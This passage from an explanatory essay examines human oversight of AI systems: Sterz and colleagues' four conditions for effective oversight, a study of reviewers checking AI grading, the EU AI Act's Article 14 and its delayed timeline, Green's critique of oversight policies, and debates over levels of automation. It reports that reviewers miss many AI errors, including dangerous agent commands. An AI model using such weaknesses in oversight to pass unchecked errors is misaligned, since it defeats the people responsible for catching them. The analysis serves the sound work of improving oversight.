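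### What a reviewer needs

None of these designs will help if the person reviewing the work can't act on what they see. Sterz and colleagues, whose team includes psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if it meets four conditions:

- **causal power**, meaning that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it
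- **epistemic access**, meaning that they know enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it
- **self-control**, meaning that they can choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent
- **fitting intentions**, meaning that they want to reduce the risk

The analyst had the power to correct the formula and good reason to want a correct valuation, but she didn't know that the date was wrong. A tester clicking through their sixtieth prompt may lack self-control in this sense. A hiring manager responsible for preventing unfair decisions may lack fitting intentions if the company judges them on how quickly they fill posts. Passi and Singh's four conditions for overseeing agents overlap with the first two conditions, power and knowledge, while Sterz and colleagues add the reviewer's state of mind and motives.

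These conditions are better for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one. Epistemic access includes knowing that a risk is present, so anyone who misses an error will usually turn out to have lacked epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because a factory robot needs different supervision from a tool that ranks university applicants. Their argument is conceptual, so a company would still have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

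They also claim that people who meet the first three conditions are morally responsible for what they oversee. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study that fits this view. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable after a drone crash than those with one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the outcome. These feelings about responsibility don't show whether a real choice made people better at preventing crashes.

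Companies can undermine a choice by making one answer harder than the other. Sterz and colleagues warn that if people must write a report whenever they override a system, they may leave a bad output alone because they can't think of a good explanation. Accepting the output takes only one click, so this friction would increase overreliance, even though it makes the process look more careful.

The reviewer also has to understand what the job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and it saved none of the work the AI was supposed to save.

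They then designed interfaces on paper in groups of three. Two groups left out accept and reject buttons for individual tests to keep reviewers from being drawn into regrading every answer. One group separated finding errors from correcting them. All the groups added ways to sort or filter the answers, so that a reviewer could start with unusual answers, the AI's low-confidence marks or students who had narrowly failed. One participant wanted to begin with the least certain marks, "where they need me most".

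The people who would do this review designed it around stakes and uncertainty. It could save a student from an unfair fail, but a reviewer who looked only at narrow fails would miss an undeserved pass. Some other ideas might make the work more pleasant but the checking worse. For instance, participants wanted an AI they could talk to like a colleague, which Faas and colleagues warn could lead to bias or overreliance. Nobody tested whether any of the paper designs helped people find more wrong marks.

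### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Most of the office and coding agents described so far would probably fall outside it unless somebody used them for a high-risk purpose.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires designers to give these systems "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, ignore, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts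 on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development.

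Requiring awareness is weak protection by itself. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, those who had heard of security problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the article singles out automation bias, since tiredness, poor motivation and other biases matter too. They point out that it specifies a stop button in some detail but leaves "understanding" vague and never mentions understanding what goes into the system.

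Before the law was final, Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues argued in *The European commitment to human-centered technology* that its terms needed a better theory of how people interact with AI. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise says that nobody has a clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when someone understands a system's limits well enough.

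The article's opening requirement, that people can oversee the system *effectively*, may turn out to be stronger than the list that follows it. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what "effectively" means. A provider could offer a stop button, a training video about automation bias and a page of explanations, and its reviewers could still miss most errors. Regulators could judge oversight better than from a list of features if the standards required providers to report how many planted errors typical reviewers catch under realistic time pressure.

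### When oversight excuses a bad system

A legal requirement for oversight can also do harm if people wrongly believe it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, proposed laws, official guidance and documents about risk-assessment tools. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a prediction or decision, such as a judge's decision whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial.

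Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. The policies allow governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms on the grounds that a person is checking them. Officials get a "false sense of security", and vendors and agencies can shift the blame to the person doing the checking.

For example, suppose an agency will use a system only if the expected loss after review is below $2 per decision. The chance of a mistake is again one in 1,000, and each mistake causes a $10,000 loss. If the agency assumes its reviewers catch 90% of mistakes, the expected loss is $1, and it approves the system. If they actually catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the expected loss is $8.64, more than four times the limit. Without human reviewers, the agency would have expected a loss of $10 and rejected the system.

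Green wants government agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. He says agencies shouldn't use an algorithm that violates basic rights or doesn't suit the decision, even with a human reviewer.

Sterz and colleagues reply to critics such as Green that dismissing oversight before defining what makes it effective would be a mistake, and they cite cases in which people caught a system's errors. More recent evidence supports both sides. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands, but in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who were better than the AI at a task improved on its results. Duolingo's proctors rejected more false alerts after the company rewrote its guidelines. So Green's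 evidence is a strong reason not to assume that oversight works, but not a reason to think it can't. Requiring evidence before use, as he demands, is compatible with the four conditions and would protect reviewers from blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

### Can high automation leave people in control?

Shneiderman, who argued against agents in 1997, later proposed that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a design can have high levels of both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the user chooses what to photograph and when, sees the picture at once and can take another.

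In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke are less optimistic. They place designs on a scale from fully manual to fully automated and argue that people find it harder to stay mentally engaged as automation increases. When a system does the analysis and recommends a decision, the person starts from its answer and has to reason backwards to judge it. Even if the interface makes them give their own answer first, they still have to make sense of an analysis they took no part in. Holmberg and colleagues therefore suggest lowering the level of automation at chosen points, though they accept high automation where little is at stake or time is short. Their paper is also an argument rather than an experiment.

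The two positions conflict less if "control" means only the power to intervene. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment had high automation and full power over the agent's code but still missed most of the silent defects. PISTA's users could correct each step, yet their results were hardly better. If control also includes knowing when to intervene, high automation can easily reduce it.

The camera avoids this problem because the user can judge the result at a glance and a bad picture does almost no harm. That makes it a favourable example, as Maes's car was in 1997. For a valuation, Shneiderman's claim is more plausible if the designer treats the parts of the job separately. Holmberg and colleagues point out that each stage of a decision can have its own level of automation. An agent could collect the accounts, write the formulas and format the workbook without interruption, but leave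 the analyst to set the valuation date, the growth forecast and the discount rate. She would control the choices that need her judgment and avoid most of the typing. She would still need a way to check that the formulas used the date she had set.
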